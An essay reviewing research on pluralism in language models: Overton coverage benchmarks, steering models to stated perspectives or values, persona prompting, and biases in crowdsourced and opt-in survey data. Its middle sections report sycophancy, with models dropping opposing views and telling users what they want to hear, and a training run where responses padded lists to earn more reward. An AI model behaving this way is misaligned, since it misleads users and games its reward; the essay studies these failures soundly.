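Supporters of this approach argue that users can't notice what a one-sided answer leaves out. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reply about climate policy that stresses economic efficiency and omits arguments about justice. A user who had never heard those arguments would not know to ask for them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) adds that seeing several views helps people choose the one closest to their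 own values. The developer doesn't have to decide which view is right, although someone still has to decide which views are reasonable.

### Which answers count as reasonable

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, who introduced the term "Overton pluralism" in 2024, distinguished correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A question's Overton window is the set of all its reasonable answers.

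A view counts as reasonable if either evidence supports it or many people hold it. This can include a little-known medical hypothesis that has some evidence behind it, as well as a widespread belief in ghosts.

In politics, the Overton window is the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time. A policy can have good evidence behind it and still lie outside the window if it lacks public support. A peer reviewer of *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) objected that a measure named after the Overton window should account for how many people hold each view. Mundada and colleagues replied that research on language models mostly treats the window as a plain set, in which a view is either in or out. *POW* (2025) instead uses the term for the range of political positions that a model will express.

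### How OvertonBench works

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built OvertonBench to measure how much of the window a model's reply covers. They let people, not software, judge whether a reply represents them:

1. They chose 60 questions on which people disagree. Fifteen are about American politics and come from an earlier study of political slant. The other 45 come from PRISM and include "Should children look after parents in their old age?"
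2. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States through Prolific, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person took three questions, so about 60 people answered each one.
3. For each question, participants wrote a short opinion of their own. They then read replies from eight models and rated how well each reply represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
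4. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other people.
5. Software grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. The political questions produced 9.6 groups on average and the PRISM questions 7.1.
6. A reply covered a viewpoint if the people in that group gave it a mean rating of at least 4.

The coverage of model *M* on question *x* is the share of viewpoints that its reply covers:

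coverage(*M*, *x*) = (1 / |*W*(*x*)|) × Σ 1{*y* ∈ *M*(*x*)}

Here |*W*(*x*)| is the number of viewpoints, and the sum adds 1 for each viewpoint *y* that the reply covers. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions.

The question about gun policy produced six viewpoints. The reply from OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them: that gun laws should be stricter, which about 61 percent of participants believed, and a mixed position that about 5 percent held. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it, which gives the reply about 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six viewpoints.

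The grouping seems to reflect real differences of opinion. When people voted on statements by others, they approved of 85 percent of those from their own group and 49 percent of those from outside it. Forty-nine percent is still high, so some of the viewpoints are probably variations on one another.

### Far from full coverage

Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 scoring highest. If a viewpoint counted as covered when any of the eight replies covered it, the score would be 0.687, so nearly a third of viewpoints were not represented well in any reply.

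Popular views were missing too. A model whose replies satisfied only the largest group on each question would get a weighted score of 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups are harder to satisfy because their members agree less about whether a reply represents them.

Perhaps no single reply can get a perfect score. The pooled figure of 0.687 combines eight replies, each of which some group liked. If a developer merged them into one long reply, each group would see its own view among views it rejects, and might rate the result below 4.

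Some viewpoints are also held by very few participants. On universal basic income, the only view that DeepSeek V3 covered belonged to about 1.7 percent of participants, or one person in a group of 60. That person's opinion may well be reasonable, but one participant does not amount to the "significant swaths of the population" in the definition. The unweighted score counts this view as much as the majority's. The number of viewpoints also varies more than seems plausible, from 3 on trans rights to 19 on firing government workers, and probably depends on the clustering as well as on what Americans think.

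The ranking depends heavily on the topic. On the political questions, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 last, while on the PRISM questions DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini was below average. The scores also measure how much a model covers without showing which topics it omits, a criticism that *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) makes of Overton studies in general.

Covering many views is different from sounding neutral, because a bland centrist answer can seem fair to both parties while representing hardly anyone. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with higher coverage tended to seem more politically slanted. The correlation between coverage and slant score was −0.41, with lower scores meaning a stronger lean toward the Democrats. I would not rely much on this correlation, because it covers only seven models and nearly disappears without o4-mini.

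### Replacing the participants with a judge

Asking 1,200 people about every new model is slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested an automated judge on the 15 political questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted a participant's rating of one reply from their written opinion and their ratings of the other seven. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for the average of the person's other seven ratings.

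They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's scores and the human ones. But in this test they replaced the human ratings with the judge's for only one model at a time, so the other seven models kept their human scores in every comparison. When all eight models are ranked by the judge's predictions alone, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. This is mostly because of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and the participants ranked seventh. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68.

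The judge is therefore a rough first filter. People need to confirm its scores for newer models, such as 0.35 for Grok-4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Did post-training broaden replies?

Post-training makes a model's answers vary less, but each answer may cover more views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the pretrained and chatbot versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions. Each version answered every question five times, and GPT-4 labeled each reply "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

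The pretrained model mostly took one side. The chatbot gave "both" far more often and was more consistent from one reply to the next. Its replies averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the pretrained model. When Lake and colleagues looked for content that appeared in the pretrained model's replies but not in the chatbot's, they found mostly unhelpful material. They concluded that post-training had gathered views once scattered across many replies into a single reply, a shift from distributional toward Overton pluralism.

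Later scores from OvertonBench support part of this. If every reply had covered exactly one viewpoint, the average score would have been 0.169. The actual average was 0.39, a little over twice as high, which is roughly what one would expect from chatbots that present two sides of an issue. But two sides are far from the full range when a question has seven to ten viewpoints. OvertonBench also didn't test any pretrained models, so the evidence that post-training caused the improvement still comes mainly from small models that are now several generations old.

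### When the user reveals a belief

The OvertonBench models answered neutral questions, but real users often state their own opinions. Mundada and colleagues tested how models respond when users do this. Their method, PluralEval, takes its reference views from online discussions. Software splits each comment into single claims, groups claims that make the same point into viewpoints, and checks which viewpoints a model's output contains. Their dataset, WildSCOPE, has about 1,200 threads from Reddit forums on economics, politics and personal disputes.

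Coverage fell when the prompt revealed a user's belief, because the models left out opposing views. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy also affected the models' judgment of what other people think. In one test on the forum about personal disputes, GPT-4.1 had to pick the more popular of two opinions, as measured by Reddit votes. Its accuracy dropped from 77.4 to 71.2 percent when the prompt included a user's belief.

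PluralEval also has weaknesses. Reddit's users are not a cross-section of any country. The judging model's ratings matched human ratings on 80 percent of 100 test pairs, and its mistakes were mostly too lenient, since it accepted opinions that were only on the same topic. Leniency alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because the same model scored replies with and without the user's belief. A reviewer also noted that the coverage test pools several replies, whereas a user normally reads one.

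*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) explains why such a failure can escape notice. Suppose half of a model's users tell it they want stricter gun laws, half tell it they oppose them, and the model agrees with everyone. Each view appears in half of the conversations, which looks like a perfect match to the population, but no user sees the opposing view. Tests of pluralism should therefore include prompts in which the user takes a position.

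Training may reduce sycophancy. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models using diverse candidate responses, then tested them on pairs of posts describing the same dispute from opposite sides. A sycophantic model tells both narrators that they did nothing wrong. Models trained with the new method did this less often than the alternatives, and they were about as likely to blame both narrators as to excuse both.

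### Rewarding a model for coverage

Fu and colleagues wanted a model to present many views without being told to. They started from ValuePrism, a collection of everyday situations paired with relevant perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed. After removing near-duplicates and filling gaps, they had about 31,000 situations with at least five perspectives each.

They first fine-tuned small models on examples that list the perspectives and then summarize them in ordinary prose. Next came reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to the same prompt and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each response could earn:

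- up to 1.5 points for coverage, the share of reference perspectives that it matched;
- up to 0.3 points for uniqueness, the share of its perspectives that did not repeat one another;
- up to 0.2 points for following the format.

A separate similarity model matched each generated perspective to at most one reference, so a vague sentence could not earn credit for several. Without the uniqueness points, responses kept growing during training as the model padded its lists to get more matches.

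The table compares the trained models with models explicitly instructed to consider several perspectives. The first score is the average probability, in percent, that a response contains a reference perspective from ValuePrism. The second is an OvertonScore from an automated judge with a changed prompt.

| Model | ValuePrism perspectives | OvertonBench, changed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, instructed | 21.2 | 0.394 |
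| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 45.6 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B, instructed | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, instructed | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training improved both scores, but much more on perspectives a language model had written than on the opinions of OvertonBench's participants. GPT-5.4 trails both trained models in the first column and leads them in the second. The small models may have partly learned how ValuePrism tends to divide up an issue, which may differ from how people do.

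### Feeling represented and finding one's view listed

Fu and colleagues changed the judge's prompt because they thought the original penalized the behavior they were training. Under the original prompt, the judge assesses whether a particular person would feel that the whole response represents their view. A supporter of strict gun laws would probably rate a reply that argues for strict gun laws higher than one that sets out all six positions fairly. Under the new prompt, the judge assesses whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's opinion.

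The new prompt is closer to the definition of Overton pluralism, which requires a response to contain the reasonable answers but doesn't require everyone to like it. However, the new prompt might not reveal a problem that the original would, such as a reply that mentions gun owners' concerns in a sentence no gun owner would recognize as their own argument. The people who hold a view are the best judges of that, so it would help to ask them whether the reply includes their view and whether it states that view as they would.

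The two prompts measure different things, so Qwen3-8B's score of 0.428 doesn't show that it beats the models that scored 0.35 to 0.41 with human raters. Fu and colleagues describe their version as an adjusted setting, not a replacement for the original benchmark.

### False balance

Critics of Overton pluralism worry about false balance, where presenting views side by side makes them look equally well supported. For one question used by Lake and colleagues, whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, their analysis treats "both" as the more pluralistic answer. But a reply that gave each side equal space would mislead a child who wanted to know what happened to the dinosaurs. The definition of a reasonable answer doesn't prevent this, because a belief can qualify just by being popular.

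Questions about values have a similar problem. OvertonBench found 13 viewpoints on gay conversion therapy, two of which accounted for 82 percent of participants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only those two, so its unweighted score was 0.15. Training a model to raise that score would push it to include the other 11 viewpoints, which the remaining 18 percent of participants held.

Supporters can reply that a model should state the support for each view. On a factual question, the support is evidence. For example, many people believe the story of the Ark, but the fossil record shows that dinosaurs died out tens of millions of years before humans existed. On a question of values, the support is how many people in a specified population hold each view. In the invented country divided over abortion, a model could describe both positions and add that the country is evenly split. If 95 percent held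 one position, the model could report that instead.

This answers most of the objection if the figures are right. A model should not guess the figures, because GPT-4.1 picked the less popular of two opinions more than a fifth of the time, even without a user's belief to sway it. National value surveys are a much better source for them.

Sometimes even a well-labeled range of views is the wrong response. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* points out that when a user announces a plan to hurt someone, a model that takes no position may seem to approve.

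### Checking that people hold the listed views

Coverage measures the share of real views that a response includes, but not how many of the views it lists are real. Suppose people hold four views on a question, and a response lists those four along with four that the model made up. Its coverage is 1.0, but its precision, the share of listed views that are real, is only 0.5. PluralEval reports both measures, whereas OvertonBench reports only coverage.

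Fu and colleagues' reward has the same gap. It penalizes a model for repeating itself, but not for adding a perspective that nobody holds, as long as that perspective differs from the others. One trained model, asked about playing video games when there is no work to do, listed ten perspectives, including a right to privacy and a duty to contribute to society. Some people may think about video games this way, but the reference perspectives also came from a language model, and a reviewer who finds a perspective plausible hasn't shown that anyone holds it.

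A model that reviews its own list of views could mistake one view worded three ways for three views. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSPECTRA*, took 762 arguments for and against positions on 100 topics from the debate website Kialo and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in the style of Reddit comments. They then mixed sentences from several arguments and asked models how many distinct opinions the passage contained. The models tended to count too many.

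The alternative, used in OvertonBench, is to ask people, but the result then depends on who answers. Wu and Bodhwani argue that a benchmark should record who judged a view reasonable, because that determines whose range of reasonable views it measures. One question in OvertonBench is whether women should be mostly homemakers, and the range it measures there is American. Comparable benchmarks for individual countries do not exist yet.

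Sixty people per question are enough to find the main views but, like BLEnD's five, too few to measure how common each view is. Even in a random sample of sixty, the 61 percent who wanted stricter gun laws would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. A developer who wants to tell users how common each view is could collect statements from about sixty people, then ask a larger probability sample about the resulting views.

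## Adapting to a stated perspective

Under steerable pluralism, a model faithfully reflects whatever perspective, group or value the user or the setting specifies. This can help people who already know where they stand and may have little use for a list of every reasonable view. The same model can help one user think through a problem from a Buddhist standpoint and help a novelist write a convincing speech for a character whose politics she dislikes.

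Sorensen and colleagues argued in 2024 for models that can adapt to a stated perspective. If developers align a model so heavily with one outlook that users can't steer it, people who don't share that outlook will find it much less useful. A steerable model also suits tasks that require consistency, since a user who names the same perspective twice should get much the same answer.

### Shifted answers and faithful answers

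A response counts as faithful if it is consistent with the chosen perspective or follows from it. An instruction can change a model's answers without making them faithful. Wu and Bodhwani suggest a test for perspectives that belong to a group whose answers are on record:

Δ = *D*(*P*₀, *P*ₕ) − *D*(*P*ₛ, *P*ₕ)

*P*ₕ is the share of the group that gives each answer, *P*₀ is the model's default answers, *P*ₛ is its answers when told to represent the group, and *D* is a distance such as total variation. If Δ is positive, the instruction brought the model's answers closer to the group's.

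Suppose 70 percent of a group answers yes to a question and a model answers yes 50 percent of the time, so the distance between them is 0.20. When told to answer as a member of the group, the model answers yes 95 percent of the time. This shift is in the right direction but too large. It turns a majority view into a nearly unanimous one, so the distance grows to 0.25 and Δ is −0.05.

Wu and Bodhwani add that the improvement should persist when the instruction is reworded. The instruction should also leave the model's answers roughly unchanged on questions where the group doesn't differ from other people. If the perspective is a value such as independence, there is no group to compare with, so a person or a scoring model has to judge whether the response follows from that value.

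### Ways to specify a perspective

A developer or user can describe a perspective in several ways:

- A country is easy to check against surveys, but it doesn't tell the model which side of a national disagreement to take.
- A demographic profile, such as a religious woman over 60, is narrower. Each added trait leaves fewer survey respondents to check the model against.
- A community, such as an online forum or a profession, may have norms of its own. A nurse's professional view can still differ from her private one.
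- A stated value, such as "independence matters more to me than tradition", describes what a person cares about and leaves the model to interpret it.
- A record of past choices shows what a person preferred, but only among the options they saw.

The first two describe who someone is and leave the model to infer what they think.

### What happens when a prompt names a country

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of mentioning a country in a prompt. They asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 pairings of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan and French in Canada. Each prompt stated the user's country ("I am from Jordan"), gave the model a persona ("Answer as if you are from Jordan") or asked for a forecast ("How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?").

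In the table, "shift" is how far answers moved from the model's default answers in English, and "gain" is how much closer they came to the answers of people in that country. Both use distances on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | User's country: shift | User's country: gain | Persona: shift | Persona: gain | Forecast: shift | Forecast: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.166 | 0.007 | 0.193 | 0.031 | 0.261 | 0.073 |
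| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.150 | 0.018 | 0.192 | 0.019 | 0.209 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.168 | 0.038 | 0.216 | 0.059 | 0.238 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.169 | −0.007 | 0.216 | 0.020 | 0.255 | 0.034 |

Forecasts beat persona prompts in all 13 pairings for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen and in 7 for Claude. With a persona prompt, the model still answers in the first person, so it may mix its default views with what it has learned about the country.

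The forecasts shifted much more than they improved. GPT-5.4's moved by 0.261 but ended up only 0.073 closer to people's answers, leaving a gap of 0.270. Part of that gap arises because the model had to pick one option, as in the test by Tao and colleagues.

The models did best on religion, and on countries whose values differ clearly from those of English-speaking ones. Jordan had the largest forecasting gain for three of the four models, while all four did poorly on Britain, Canada and the United States. Qwen's forecasts for those three countries were worse than its default answers. All the models had trouble forecasting trust in institutions, whatever the country. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated it in India and underestimated the high trust in China. Models that relied mostly on what a country is famous for would produce this pattern. Regional training did not solve the problem, since forecasts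 by Jais, an Arabic-focused model, on average moved away from people's answers in the three Arabic-speaking countries.

It isn't obvious that a model should adapt at all when a user mentions a country. Someone who writes "I am from Jordan" hasn't asked for the typical Jordanian opinion, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether the model should give it.

Country prompts can also distort the differences between countries. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models simulate 300 respondents per country on value and personality questions. When the prompt gave only the country, the simulated countries differed from one another 1.8 to 5 times as much as the real ones. This may be because 300 respondents with the same one-line description tend to give the same answer, which widens the differences between countries.

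Detailed personas had the opposite effect, shrinking the differences between countries to between 14 and 59 percent of their real size. Yet on standard distance measures, these personas usually came closest to each country's answers. A developer who checked only those measures would probably have chosen a method that erased much of the difference between countries. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that the personas' design may partly explain this result, because software drew their traits from a fixed list without regard to country.

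### Consulting models trained on communities

Instead of relying on what one model associates with a label, a developer can consult models trained on what different communities write. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, fine-tuned six copies of a small model, Mistral 7B, on news and social media from the American left, center and right. A main model passes the user's question to these community models and uses their comments in one of three ways:

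1. For Overton pluralism, it reads all the comments and combines them into one reply.
2. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and bases its reply on that.
3. For distributional pluralism, it calculates the probability of each answer separately for each comment, then takes a weighted average, Σ*wᵢPᵢ*. The weights *wᵢ* could be, for example, each party's share of registered voters.

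The main model needs no retraining, so the method also works with many commercial models that outsiders can't modify. If the system underrepresents a community, a developer can add a small model for it. Feng and colleagues tested this with small models trained on CultureBank's entries for Asia and Africa. Adding one of them reduced the distance from survey answers in Asian and African countries by 5 to 7 percent on average. The experiment shows that small models can be added separately, although treating all of Africa as one community is coarse.

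In 2024 tests, the community models made ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, more accurate. When asked whether a given value would support an action, oppose it or could go either way, ChatGPT was right 73 percent of the time with the community models and 66 percent with a prompt that asked for pluralism. On American survey questions, its accuracy at picking a demographic group's most common answer rose from 53 to 56 percent. But only about half of the community models' comments showed up in the main model's combined replies.

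A year later, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) found in *VITAL* that simpler methods often did better on health questions. Their benchmark has about 13,000 situations and 5,400 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as vaccination, organ donation and end-of-life care. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when chatbots had to reason from a specified value.

| Chatbot | No special instruction | Instruction to reflect the value | Modular Pluralism |
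|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 19.8 | 27.6 | 35.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 30.5 | 29.5 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.7 | 68.2 | 41.8 |
| ChatGPT | 65.6 | 69.8 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72.1 | 72.0 | 58.2 |

The community models raised the scores of the two Llama 2 chatbots, which were low anyway, and lowered those of the stronger chatbots. Prompting also covered more views than Modular Pluralism in Overton-style replies, although the automated score tended to be higher for longer replies. Modular Pluralism did relatively better at matching distributions, and sometimes came first.

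The community models were a poor fit for the subject. One situation in VITAL is about donating one's only kidney. None of the community models' comments mentioned autonomy or religious belief, so the main model had no such comments to draw on. Shetty and colleagues also tried replacing the community models with ordinary Mistral models prompted to play roles such as a patient or a community health worker. Six of these covered 44 percent of the relevant values and ten covered 49 percent, compared with 48 percent for the specially trained models. Today's models are much stronger than any in these tests, so comments from other models probably help them less, except perhaps with communities whose writing is rarely online.

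### Speaking for a group

Critics object that a model told to speak for a group may repeat what outsiders think of that group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) explains why this could happen. People rarely mention their own identity when they write online. A text that mentions "a blind person" may well have a sighted author, and models learn from text by both blind and sighted people.

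The researchers tested the idea with 3,200 American participants and 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open-ended questions as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same questions after being told to speak from the perspective of each identity. The researchers collected 100 responses per group and source, then used six measures to check whether the models' responses were closer to the members' own answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

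Four models and six measures gave each identity 24 comparisons on the question of what it is like to belong to the group. The models were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. Political questions had 48 comparisons per identity, and the counts were 32 for nonbinary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The problem didn't appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to reword one more positively.

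When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border. This is an example of misportrayal, because a blind person would probably talk about immigration itself rather than their vision.

Wang and colleagues also found flattening, the portrayal of a group as more uniform than it is. On nearly every measure, all four models gave less varied responses than people did. When responses were sorted into five categories, 100 responses from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Raising the temperature made GPT-4 incoherent before its responses became as varied in meaning as people's. Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought answers closer to those of Black participants, but some difference remained.

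These models are old, but Wang and colleagues trace both problems to training models to produce likely continuations of web text, which is still how developers start. Later models had similar problems. Penn State researchers questioned more than 1,500 personas from models including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that the personas used stereotypical language about minority groups more than real people with similar backgrounds did. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that better cultural alignment consistently came with less diversity, as models moved toward majority preferences.

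### Letting users state their own values

Supporters of steering can accept all of this and reply that the problem is guessing values from identity. Users could instead state their values, either in their own words or by choosing from a list. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) describes both options.

Evidence on what predicts people's judgments mostly supports this reply. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict people's ratings on subjects such as hate speech, morality and politics. They gave the model either the person's demographics, a sample of their other ratings, a short written description of their values, or no information about them, and measured how much each kind of information reduced the prediction error.

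On the four largest datasets, other ratings helped most. The written descriptions kept over 70 percent of that benefit, while demographics usually added little. Demographics helped more than the descriptions only for American political opinion, where party affiliation was highly predictive.

A language model wrote most of these descriptions from people's ratings. The result therefore shows that a paragraph about values can capture a lot about a person, but not that people can write that paragraph themselves. In PRISM, participants' stated priorities only weakly matched the reasons for their choices, which suggests that many people would find it hard.

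Models also differ in how far they follow a stated value. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tested 32 values with instructions ranging from "strongly values" to "strongly rejects". Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 changed their answers a lot in both directions. Claude 4 and Phi-4 changed theirs little, especially when told to reject values such as benevolence, which may be what their developers want. Instructions about conformity had little effect on average across models, so a user who mainly wants to do what their family expects might get the same advice as everyone else.

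A model that adapts to a user's identity rather than their values can give advice that conflicts with those values. For example, a user asking how to care for an elderly mother might come from a country where 80 percent of people think that children should care for their parents at home. A model steered by nationality would recommend that the mother move in with the user. This reflects the majority view, but one in five users from that country disagrees with it. If the model also oversimplifies the country's views, it may leave out paid help or assume that a daughter will do the work.

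Now the user adds, "What matters most to me is that she keeps her independence." The model can start with ways for the mother to stay in her own home, such as a stair lift, delivered meals or a visiting nurse, and suggest asking her what she wants. The user can see whether the advice follows from the value and correct the model if it doesn't. Another user from the same country who sees care as a personal duty can say so and get advice about taking their own mother in.

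Nationality still helps the model work out facts, such as which services exist, what the law requires of adult children and how relatives may react. A stated value also does not override the mother's medical needs. If she needs constant care, a faithful reply should explain that living alone is no longer safe and suggest the arrangement that leaves her the most freedom.

Many users will ask the question without mentioning a value, and some won't know what they value until they see the options. For them, the model can start by presenting the range of options, then adjust its advice once they say which considerations matter most.

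## Who is counted in crowdsourced data and in probability surveys

Several of the approaches described so far depend on estimates of how common each view is. Matching a population's answers requires the share of people who give each one, and so does presenting several views without false balance. Community datasets record what some people posted, answered or preferred, and those people may differ from the rest of the population.

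### How people go missing

Suppose an online study asks people in Morocco whether a chatbot should mention God to a grieving user. A farmer without internet access can't take part. This is a coverage problem, because the study's way of reaching people leaves out part of the population. A shopkeeper who is online but has never heard of the survey platform is missing because of selection, the process that determines which reachable people are invited or find the study themselves. A nurse who ignores an invitation adds to nonresponse.

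These gaps distort the result only if the missing people would have answered differently. The error is then a bias, which pushes the estimate in the same direction every time researchers repeat the study. A larger sample reduces random error, which comes from chance in who is picked, but it doesn't reduce bias if the extra participants come from the same kinds of people as before.

When farmers are underrepresented, weighting can reduce bias by counting each participating farmer's answers more heavily. But this assumes that participating farmers think like those who didn't take part, and farmers with internet access may think differently from those without it.

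### What 200,000 volunteers are worth

In 2018, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula for the exact error of a sample average, however researchers obtained the sample. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, used it to explain why some very large surveys were wrong:

sample average − population average = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*) / *n*) × *σ*

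Here *N* is the population size, *n* is the sample size, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the opinion in the population. The symbol *ρ* is the correlation, across the whole population, between taking part (1 for yes, 0 for no) and holding the opinion. Random selection keeps *ρ* extremely close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when participants volunteer.

Suppose 200,000 of a country's 200 million adults volunteer for a poll. The country is evenly split on the question, and *ρ* is only 0.005, which means that 11.6 of every 10,000 supporters take part, compared with 8.4 of every 10,000 opponents. The square-root term is about 31.6 and *σ* is 0.5, so the error is 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.5, or 0.079. The poll would show 57.9 percent support, although true support is 50 percent. A standard margin of error, which treats the volunteers as a random sample, would be about 0.2 points.

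The effective sample size is the number of randomly chosen people whose average would typically be off by as much:

*n* / (*N* − *n*) × 1 / *ρ*² = (1 / 999) × 40,000 ≈ 40

So the 200,000 volunteers give about as much information about the average as 40 people picked at random. If 400,000 people volunteered with the same imbalance between supporters and opponents, the poll would still find 57.9 percent, and it would still be about as informative as a random sample of 40. With only 300 volunteers, the bias would be just as large, and random error would add a margin of about 6 points either way.

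### Surveys that failed against official counts

Researchers can rarely calculate *ρ*, because they would need to know the true answer. Vaccination was an exception, since governments counted the doses. In the spring of 2021, a survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week in the United States, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000. Bradley and colleagues compared both with official figures for the share of adults who had received a first dose. By May, the Facebook survey was 17 percentage points too high and Household Pulse was 14 points too high. At its worst, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people. A poll by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses, was much closer to the official figures.

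Household Pulse started with a random sample of addresses, but fewer than one in ten people invited replied. Its weights corrected for education and race as well as age and sex, but the estimate was still badly wrong. Random selection helps much less when most of the selected people don't answer.

A comparison in India had a similar result. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compared the international version of the Facebook survey, with a median sample of 25,000, with one by the polling firm CVoter, with a median of 2,700. Both overestimated first-dose vaccination from May to September 2021, and the larger Facebook survey was further off.

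In *Big data, big problems* (2021), the team behind the American Facebook survey replied that Meng's framework doesn't account for errors other than sampling bias, such as people misreporting whether they are vaccinated, and that it can't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. If a survey is 10 points too high every month, the change from one month to the next is still right. This is a fair defense as long as the bias stays steady. A developer could use such a survey to notice that a country's norms are shifting, but not to tell users what share of the country accepts something today.

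### Comparing how people are recruited

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* covers many more topics than vaccination. Pew, an American research organization, surveyed 29,937 adults in six samples in June and July 2021. Three samples came from opt-in sources, and three from panels that recruit by mailing invitations to random home addresses. Pew gave all six the same questionnaire, weighted them the same way, and compared their answers with 28 benchmarks from government sources, including voting records and large federal surveys.

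The table shows the average error in percentage points. Pew had benchmarks for separate groups on 25 of the 28 questions.

| | Opt-in samples | Probability-based panels |
|---|---|---|
| All adults, 28 benchmarks | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Adults aged 18 to 29, 25 benchmarks | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| Hispanic adults, 25 benchmarks | 10.8 | 3.6 |

Much of the error in opt-in samples seems to come from what Pew calls bogus respondents, who make little effort to answer truthfully and usually say yes. In these samples, 19 percent of Hispanic adults and 15 percent of young adults said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1 to 2 percent in the probability-based panels.

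Some of these people may not be young or Hispanic. According to slides from a Pew Research Center lecture, a sizable share of respondents in some subgroups of opt-in samples may not belong to the group. Weighting can't fix this, because it relies on what people say about themselves. If Hispanic adults are underrepresented, weighting also makes each person wrongly recorded as Hispanic count for more. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024), a methods paper that builds on the Pew study, notes that some opt-in subgroups remained highly biased after weighting.

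All three probability-based panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, even though the weights accounted for volunteering and voter registration. People who agree to join a survey panel are evidently more likely to vote. Two of the opt-in samples came within 1 point, and the third was 3 points too high. Pew also runs one of the probability-based panels, so it has a stake in the comparison, though its benchmarks come from outside sources.

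All this evidence concerns facts about people's lives, because no government keeps an official count of opinions. The difference may sometimes be smaller for opinions. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) says that opt-in and probability-based polls can give similar results on what adults as a whole think about a topic, such as whether they approve of the president. Opt-in polls are less reliable for young adults and for rare beliefs and behaviors, such as support for political violence, which makes them a weaker source for a developer looking for minority views.

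### What "nationally representative" means

Many papers call a sample "nationally representative" when its members match the country on a few characteristics. The phrase doesn't describe how people got into the pool. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who created Community Alignment, use it for the matched volunteers whom YouGov recruited for their study of chatbot replies. They avoid the word "representative" for the balanced subsets of their dataset, which match the population on fewer characteristics.

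The Cooperative Election Study is a large American survey that YouGov conducts by sample matching. YouGov starts with a target sample that resembles the electorate or adult population and finds a similar panel member for each person in it. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) tested this method by comparing the survey's estimates with each state's result in the 2024 presidential election. In small states such as Vermont and Wyoming, the errors in the estimates for Donald Trump were small enough to be explained by chance. In California and Texas, which had the biggest samples, the errors exceeded ten standard deviations.

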